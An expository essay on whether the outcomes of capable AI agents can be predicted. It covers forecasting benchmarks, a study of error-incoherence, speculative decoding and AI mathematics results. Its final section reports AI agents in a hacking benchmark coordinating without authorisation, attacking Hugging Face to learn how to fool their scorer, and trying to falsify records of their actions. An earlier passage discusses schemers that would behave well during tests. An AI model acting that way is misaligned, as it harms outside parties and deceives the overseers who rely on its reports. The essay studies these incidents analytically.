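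Even a clear lead in accuracy can rest on very little evidence. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compares them with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, for 16 races on the day before the election. The superforecasters had the better average Brier score, 0.086 against the market's 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where votes were still being counted. About four fifths of the gap comes from Iowa, Kansas, Michigan and Ohio, where the Democrats won after the superforecasters had given them a higher chance than the market did. Polling errors often run in the same direction across states, so the 16 races provide much less evidence than 16 independent tests would.

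### AI systems against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describes its design as of 2025. The benchmark issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions" that a program generates from statistics, for example whether an inflation measure will have risen by a given date. The other half are "market questions" from prediction platforms, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

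Since forecasters answer different questions, the benchmark adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. In October 2025, superforecasters had a score of 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected the models to catch up in November 2026, give or take about a year.

AI models caught up with superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines several language models with a search for recent news, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

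Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and made few updates, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally forecast. Another objection was that the market questions come with a recent market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

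GPT-4.5 is a good forecaster that is easy to predict. Anyone who knows the market price can predict its forecast almost perfectly, and so gains almost nothing from hearing it. ForecastBench now converts its scores to an index on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100 percent is perfect and 50 percent corresponds to an uninformed guess. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that repeating the market price given in the prompt would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The benchmark's own test models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so nearly all of their apparent skill on these questions came from the market.

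Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market price they were shown, and 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each passes an uncorrected test, which is fair in their case because other people had singled them out in advance. The human forecasts in this comparison came from 39 people and covered 57 market questions.

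Metaculus tests AI systems against a human team that makes new forecasts each season. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The bots did not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then combined the ten bots' forecasts into one forecast and the ten professionals' into another. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) added another season. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero would mean the teams were equally good, and a negative score means the professionals were ahead.

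| Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −11.3 | −8.9 | −17.7 | −20.0 | −1.25 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons, but neither of the 2026 differences was. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Someone could therefore have expected the professionals to do better on any given question and still have had little idea which team would have the better average. The best individual humans kept a small lead. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four of them did so in the summer.

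By November, AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans on traditional questions, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. He thought it was still unclear how well they do on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Where the comparison with chess ends

Forecasting illustrates the claim about outcomes less well than chess does, because a chess player steers the game towards a result, while a forecaster doesn't steer the event being forecast. You can predict that Kasparov will probably win a game just from knowing that he is playing. But knowing that a superforecaster has studied the Iowa Senate race doesn't help you predict who will win it until you hear the forecast. Before then, you can only predict how accurate the forecast will be.

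The separation does not hold when forecasters can influence the event. Nottingham argues that the forecast then depends on the forecaster's plans, because someone who wants the event to happen and finds its probability too low will make a better plan and then have to revise the forecast. Nottingham also suggests that anyone who understands an event well enough to predict it confidently should know how to change it. A reader replied that they could confidently predict tomorrow's sunrise but could not stop it.

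A forecaster who bets on the forecasts is closer to a chess player, because the forecaster is trying to make money and other traders are competing for it. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder said it could not multiply the money by as much again, because it had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

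Forecasting accuracy also has a ceiling that depends on the question. The best possible forecaster would give the same probabilities for the first ball drawn in a fair lottery as anyone who had counted the balls. You can therefore predict the expert's forecast exactly, and you would learn nothing from hearing it. The AI researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, think that elections and other geopolitical events are close enough to this that trained humans are already near the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such people, particularly in teams. We would see rough parity in 2026 if they are right, but also if AI systems were passing the human level as they improved.

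Skilled forecasters may also be able to predict one another better than an amateur can predict them. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) summarise the theory behind this, in which ideal reasoners with the same prior beliefs should move closer together as they receive the same information. If they also share their opinions, and it is common knowledge that they are rational, any remaining disagreement should disappear. Hanson and Cowen (2007), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, conclude that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree. They suspect that people disagree knowingly mostly because of random influences on their beliefs and because each person assumes that they reason better than others.

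In one small example, Alexander asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Two AI systems gave probabilities of 7 and 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent, depending on how one read the question's ambiguous wording. Each could have guessed the others' answers fairly well. In chess, too, Stockfish's moves match those of strong players more often than those of weak ones.

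An amateur might have said 30 percent, but could probably have come much closer after reading the research. The first system had cited 212 sources in five minutes. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the company behind the second system, thinks that AI's main advantage is speed and thoroughness. He writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and that the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. But forecasters who read the same sources can also make the same mistakes. Nobody will be able to score the three answers about colds until 2040.

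## What experiments on language models show

Unlike Kasparov, a language model can attempt the same task thirty times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can measure how consistent its outcomes are. Better models succeed more often, as we might expect if more capable agents produce more predictable outcomes. But one team has found that on hard tasks, their remaining failures can become less consistent.

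### Two ways to fail

Many fears about advanced AI concern a machine that steadily pursues the wrong goal. In the standard example, the owner of a paperclip company asks an AI to maximize production, and it covers the Earth with paperclip factories. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this story assumes the AI would be "supercoherent". An AI might instead fail because it pursues no consistent goal. He called such an agent a "hot mess" and observed that humans often fit this description, even though they are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet.

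He backed this up with a small survey. Four people listed 60 entities, including machine learning models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single consistent set of goals. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The opinions of eleven people are weak evidence, and they may have another explanation. One reader suggested that an amoeba can't show much inconsistency because it can do so little, while more intelligent things act in many more situations. Another commenter noted that by the survey's standard a thermostat is a more coherent agent than Google.

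Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that outputs 13 every time has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is 9. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but its average answer is right, so all of its error comes from variance.

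Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

It is 0 for the model that always says 13 and 1 for the model that alternates. A model that steadily pursued a wrong goal would have a value near 0, and one that pursued no consistent goal would have a value near 1.

### What the measurements found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were among the leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and across 57 subjects (MMLU), fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench), and filling in questionnaires about such things as whether the model would accept being switched off.

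Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples with each question and collected three answers per set. They also had the leading models give a probability for every option, so that an uncertain model could divide the probability among options instead of picking one at random. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of each bug's automatic tests the model's code passed.

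The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This held for every task and every leading model in the study. In an extreme case, on a questionnaire item about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so the pattern might have reflected difficulty alone. To check, the researchers divided each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. By contrast, changing a model's settings to let it think for longer improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence.

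The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by how long a large Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared smaller and larger Qwen3 models. The larger models' errors were more consistent on the easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, because bias on those fell faster than variance as the models grew. Google's Gemma 3 models also became slightly less consistent with size on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. The researchers conclude that on hard tasks greater size leaves error-incoherence unchanged or increases it.

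A simpler test in the same paper used small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, trained from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then had to make the descent using its own predictions. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but again their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

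### Fewer errors, less consistent errors

Error-incoherence describes what a model's errors are like, not how many it makes, and it can rise while the number of errors falls, or the reverse. The larger models therefore did not necessarily fail more often.

An automatic test in SWE-bench is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a model passes the test with probability p, its average error is 1 − p. Its average score is also 1 − p below a perfect score, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so on a single test it equals p, the model's success rate.

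| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The model in the bottom row is almost completely incoherent by this measure, yet it is by far the easiest to predict.

With several tests, variance's share of the error can also fall as a model improves. Suppose a model always fails two tests out of ten and passes each of the other eight half the time. Its average error is 0.6, and a third of that is variance. If a better model always passes the eight but still always fails the two, its error is 0.2 and none of it is variance. How the share changes therefore depends on whether progress removes occasional failures or turns constant failures into occasional ones. This might explain the difference between easy and hard questions, since a larger model has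 mostly occasional failures left to remove on the easy ones, while on the hard ones it may go from always wrong to sometimes right. The study didn't test this explanation.

The results are therefore weak evidence against the claim that a more capable agent's success is easier to predict, but they matter more for predicting what happens when the agent fails. If an AI fails by consistently pursuing a goal such as making paperclips, someone who knows the goal can foresee where the failure will lead, but nobody can if the AI fails differently each time. A predictor may become more confident that a task will get done but less able to say what will happen if it doesn't.

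People also give more capable models longer and more complex tasks, so a model may be very reliable on last year's tasks and much less reliable on current ones.

Combining repeated attempts reduces inconsistent errors. If a model is right 90 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority of three attempts is right at least 97 percent of the time. Voting doesn't help a model that always makes the same mistake. Averaging o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions over groups of up to 32 attempts reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the size of the group and left the bias unchanged. Combining attempts works for exam questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

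### The argument over the word "incoherence"

The original version of the study called its measure "incoherence". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objected that the measure has little to do with the word's normal meaning. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would almost never go wrong but would count as hugely incoherent because nearly all of its error would be variance. The measure would also rate a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gave the same answer to every question.

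Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model. He thought people would be much better off with the other model than with one that had the same errors in a consistent direction. If the other model pursued a goal that nobody had trained into it, different copies would pursue different goals, and so would the same copy at different times. This seems right, but it is reassuring only about failures that need many copies or a long time to cause damage.

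Another member of the team conceded that the word had confused readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. He added that the team had not studied other kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, calling parts of it sloppy, and the team revised it. The paper now uses "error-incoherence".

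RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about model size. RobertM thought most of the experiments showed larger models to be equally coherent or more so, and noted that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, since incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings. But those two appear to be the opinion survey and the downhill walkers, which leaves the mixed result as the only one about actual language models. Sohl-Dickstein's more modest conclusion, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent, fits the data better than either side's stronger statements.

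The finding about length held up better, though its cause is unclear. One critic argued that comparing attempts at the same question doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. On many questions, short reasoning can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while long reasoning could lead to any of them, so the extra scatter would come from the question and not from the model. Someone who only wants to know what to expect can still use the correlation without knowing its cause.

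Another commenter observed that inconsistency is sometimes the best strategy. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a writer who asks a model for ideas doesn't want the same one every time. This objection applies less to the coding results, because the researchers scored whether the code passed the tests. Two attempts that fixed a bug in different ways counted as the same outcome, so unpredictable actions didn't count against a model.

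The deeper disagreement was about what the results imply for much more capable systems. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models have to learn to pursue goals, and that only a vanishingly small share of possible systems act as optimizers. RobertM replied, with help from an answer by Claude, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training produces those easily. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that nearly every useful property takes work to instil. For him, the open question is whether a model learns the right goal before or after it becomes good at pursuing goals.

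A reader who defended the study argued that if models became very good at pursuing goals before they acquired the right ones, their failures should be competent and consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against the fear that models will develop in that order, though he suggested that a fair summary would call this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

RobertM also raised the possibility of a model that hides its real goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about a result nobody wanted. But a schemer that behaved well during tests would make only ordinary mistakes while being measured. The method needs tasks with a known right answer, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show what a model would do in a situation the tests leave out. The predictor watching the medical AI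 had the same problem before the second drug appeared.

Since the study, developers have released several generations of stronger models, which make fewer errors on the same questions. That alone doesn't determine whether the remaining errors are more consistent or less.

### What people expect of a model

A model may succeed very reliably on some tasks and still surprise people who don't know which tasks those are. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people predict where a model will succeed. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task.

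For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they often assumed that skills go together in a model as they do in a person. This assumption was wrong for Llama 2, an early model from Meta, which correctly worked out a quantity in economics but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of soccer players swapping positions in one puzzle, then failed an almost identical one.

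Vafa and colleagues show that this kind of mistake can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve multivariable calculus problems may trust it with all of mathematics, and end up with more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

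To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained a program to reproduce people's judgments and compared its estimates with the performance of eight language models. GPT-4, the strongest model, matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. In the second case, it scored 0.379, while Alpaca, one of the smallest models, scored 0.392.

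With that weighting, the score almost equals the average probability of failure that people gave on the questions a model failed. So people would have given GPT-4 about a 62 percent chance of success on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61 percent. That one-percentage-point difference, from 500 pairs of questions, is weak evidence that better models mislead people more. The scores would be about the same if people had given every model a 60 percent chance on every question. This is perhaps unsurprising, because people had seen only one answer and didn't know which model had produced it.

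In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), participants made economic choices, for example about taking risks or sharing money, and then predicted what an AI would choose on a person's behalf. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's choice. Individual predictions also tended to follow the participant's own choice, much as a chess novice guesses that Kasparov will play the move the novice would play. The AI chose differently from the participants, but the experiment gives no evidence that it chose better. An AI's actions can therefore be hard to predict even without a capability gap.

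People both overestimate and underestimate what AI can do. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that users can usually find out a model's version or price, but have to guess how well its size translates into success at their own task. It cites evidence that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate and twice as confident. It also argues that people often underestimate AI most where working with it would help them most. Both errors matter because users have to make decisions about particular tasks, and expecting the better model to succeed is not enough for that.

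### Predicting success from the task

A more systematic method predicts success on particular questions fairly well. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated questions on 18 scales of what is required to answer them. Most of the scales cover a kind of reasoning or a field of knowledge. The levels run from 0, meaning that the question doesn't require it at all, to "5 or above".

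One example is a well-known test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it requires understanding that she has a false belief. The question may have a level of 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Another scale measures how unusual a question is. Another measures how much work it involves, because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one.

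A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the demand on the second scale exceeds its ability. Unlike an overall test score, this comparison gives a reason for the prediction.

The researchers had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and gave the questions to 15 other models. For each of the 15, they trained a simple statistical program to predict success from the ratings and a measure of how easy the question was to guess. A program's score is how often it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. On an average that gives more weight to the more accurate models, the programs scored 84 percent on familiar kinds of task, 81 percent on tasks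 left out of the training, and 75 percent on entire benchmarks left out of the training. Guessing would score 50 percent, and so would using the model's average test result, which is the same for every question.

This is good evidence that a weak predictor can predict a stronger agent's success without predicting its actions. The statistical program doesn't have access to the text of the questions and couldn't answer them, yet it predicts fairly well which ones OpenAI's o1 will get right. A small Llama model that read the questions and learned to predict o1's success did about equally well on familiar tasks. Both learned from thousands of o1's earlier successes and failures, so their predictions are based on its track record, just as a chess rating is based on past games.

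The results don't show that success becomes steadily easier to predict as models improve. The table shows results for four of the 15 models. "Always betting one way" means betting every time on whichever outcome, success or failure, is more common for that model.

| Model | Questions right | Bets won by always betting one way | Pairs ranked correctly from demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 90% | 79% |
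| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 59% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 71% | 88% |
| o1 | 84% | 84% | 85% |

The outcomes of Babbage, the weakest model, are the easiest to predict because it nearly always fails. Outcomes are hardest to predict when a model succeeds about half the time, so greater ability makes them more predictable only beyond that point. The demand ratings distinguished GPT-4o's successes from its failures better than o1's. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the collection has too few questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail.

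Moving to unfamiliar benchmarks also hurt the predictions more for reasoning models such as o1, the most capable in the study, than for the others. This may again be due to the shortage of hard questions.

The demand ratings also measure only what a model can do. A model that could answer correctly might still refuse, flatter the user or take a shortcut. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on the same collection of questions in work on measuring propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. A good forecast of an agent's outcomes depends on both ability and propensity, just as a bet on Kasparov depends on both his skill and his trying to win.

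### A small model guesses a large one's words

Speculative decoding, a common technique for speeding up large language models, also provides a measure of how well a small model predicts a larger one's actions. A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a slow pass through the whole network. In speculative decoding, a small, fast "draft" model predicts the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the predictions in a single pass and keeps those that come before the first one it rejects.

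If the large model always picks its most likely token, it accepts the draft model's token only when the two match. If it samples tokens at random from its probabilities, it accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model give that token. After a rejection, it samples a replacement from probabilities adjusted so that the finished text follows exactly the same distribution as text from the large model alone.

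The average acceptance rate is the overlap between the two models' probabilities, Σ min(p, q). Suppose the draft model gives "river" 60 percent and "lake" 40 percent, and the large model gives them 80 and 20 percent. The overlap is 60 + 20 = 80 percent, so the large model accepts four guesses in five on average.

Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias described the method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023). In one test, they used smaller versions of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, as draft models for the full version, which has 137 billion parameters. When the full model always chose its most likely token, it accepted 61 percent of the guesses from a version with 100 million parameters, 71 percent from one with 2 billion and 75 percent from one with 8 billion.

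Applying results from speculative decoding to Vinge's principle is an inference, because the method was not designed to test it. If that inference is sound, a weaker predictor foresees fewer of a stronger model's actions, but the decline is gradual. A model more than a thousand times smaller than LaMDA still correctly predicted three in five of its tokens. However, this comparison varies only the predictor. Testing whether a model becomes harder to predict as it becomes more capable would require pairing the same draft model with larger and larger models.

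The rates also overstate how predictable the large model is. Many tokens are trivial to predict, such as the end of a long word or a closing bracket. The large model also corrects the draft model after every mistake, so the draft model is like a spectator who sees each of Kasparov's moves before guessing the next. If the draft model had to predict 20 tokens in a row without correction, with an independent 75 percent chance of getting each one right, it would get them all right about three times in a thousand.

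Some of the tokens the draft model misses don't matter, because the large model has only worded the same thing differently. Others may determine whether the answer is right. In a mathematical proof, a draft model might predict most of the words and symbols but miss the one substitution that makes the proof work.

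## What deployed agents and AI mathematics show

In 2026 AI systems settled conjectures that mathematicians had failed to resolve for decades. These results are a useful test of the claim because everyone knows the goal, a correct proof or disproof, and mathematicians or a proof-checking program can confirm that a system has reached it. That July, AI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their goal was much less clear, and people's first explanations of it were wrong.

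### More solutions than the record suggested

In mid-2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Few mathematicians had expected programs to get that good so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But olympiad problems have known answers, so the result didn't necessarily mean that AI would contribute much to research. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt called an olympiad gold medal "a pretty good baseline" for what to expect of the leading models.

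It was always safe to predict that somebody would solve more open problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of them unsolved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved" over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. That is between five and six a month, though some changed only because someone had rediscovered or checked an old solution.

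The size of the increase was much harder to foresee. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that people and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. A forecaster who relied on this history would have expected at most two in six months, even at the record pace. A forecast that more problems would be solved would have been correct, as it would in almost any year.

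### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form a triangle with three such pairs, and four points can have five. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) calls this a deceptively straightforward question. Erdős conjectured that for very large numbers of points, the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

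Many mathematicians considered this the most significant AI result so far, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. A week later, human researchers adapted the technique and disproved another major conjecture. Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's choices, they could use the idea once they had seen it.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, nearby inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture was that distant inputs must then give different outputs too, so that one could always work out the input from the output.

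In July 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable. It takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and returns these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed it with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credits a person, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

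Finding the map was far harder than checking it. Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. For polynomials of this degree, the determinant could contain about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them must cancel. Each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. A search that tried one combination of coefficients after another would have been very unlikely to succeed.

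Mathematicians have since worked out where the example comes from. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. Tao builds the counterexample from this simple fact, though he still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. Someone who reads his account first might wonder why nobody refuted the conjecture for 87 years.

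Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open, which was a couple of days out of date. Mathematicians seldom publish probabilities for how likely they think a conjecture is to be true, so it is hard to tell how surprised they should have been by the answer.

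An AI system can't choose whether a conjecture is true. So before July, someone could have been confident that a sufficiently capable system would get the Jacobian conjecture right, with no idea whether it would prove or disprove it.

### The method and the answer

In djbinder's count, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So although these two famous results were both disproofs, the count doesn't support the guess that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

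A larger collection has almost the same share of counterexamples. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 78 of the 372 results, or 21 percent, are counterexamples. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Forty-two percent came with a complete computer-checked proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

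Even experts who knew the methods couldn't tell where they would work. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, collects mathematicians' comments from the days after the release. In it, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had taken it further. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". Although he knew the trick better than almost anyone, he was stunned by where the model used it.

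Another result in the release answers the question of whether any algorithm can determine which equations like *y*² = *x*³ − 2 have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. Work on fractions had stalled because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof doesn't need such a definition.

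The order of the results was also surprising. The Riemann hypothesis (RH), which has consequences for how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on the centre line of a strip. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin sliver of the strip. OpenAI's model excluded them from a quarter of it, an eighth on each side. Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called this a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis about six weeks later.

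### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had contacted each other on a message board that nobody had authorised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

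The broad kind of behaviour was no surprise. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wrote that people had long predicted something like this "in the macro", but had not personally expected agents to recruit one another or persuade some to give up their own chances for the good of the group.

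The broad forecast is easier when there are many agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent in a thousand would try to contact the others without permission, and that each decides independently. Any particular agent would almost certainly not try, but the chance that none of 20,000 would try is 0.999^20,000, or about two in a billion. Once a few have started, the agents no longer decide independently. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message.

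In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had badly wrong before she helped investigate the incident. She had assumed that a few agents were involved, that they had communicated only incidentally, and that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks. She had not expected them to sacrifice themselves for one another or to try to falsify records of their actions.

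The agents had found a way to produce the right answers within about four hours. They held back because they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers and would fail any agent that had cheated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by another of the investigators, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some had other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task.

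### A familiar goal or a misjudged one

On one reading, the agents had an ordinary goal, to do well on the test, and pursued it by means that nobody foresaw. The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given tasks that turned out to be impossible. A LessWrong commenter cites an estimate in the METR report that 30 to 40 percent of the programs in ExploitGym can't be exploited in the intended way, and argues that impossible tasks are one of the surest ways to make agents cheat. Nearly all the participants, perhaps all, had started on ExploitGym tasks, which also suggests that the test itself contributed heavily to their behavior.

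On the other reading, the people who set the tasks misjudged the agents' goal. They wanted each agent to work alone and use the intended weakness. Someone who thought the agents shared this goal would have expected them to report that the task was impossible or give up. The claim that outcomes are predictable applies only when the predictor knows the agent's goal, so on this reading it doesn't apply here.

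Both readings explain some of the behaviour, because "do well on the test" and "do the task as intended" lead to the same actions until a task becomes impossible. But some of the behaviour fits neither. Several agents volunteered for experiments that put their scores at risk and ended their work early, and many helped others when it did nothing for their own task. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that hundreds of agents adopted another agent's goal of hacking the site, which no human had given them. A spectator can assume that Kasparov will keep trying to win throughout a game, but an agent that can adopt another agent's goal may not keep the one it started with.

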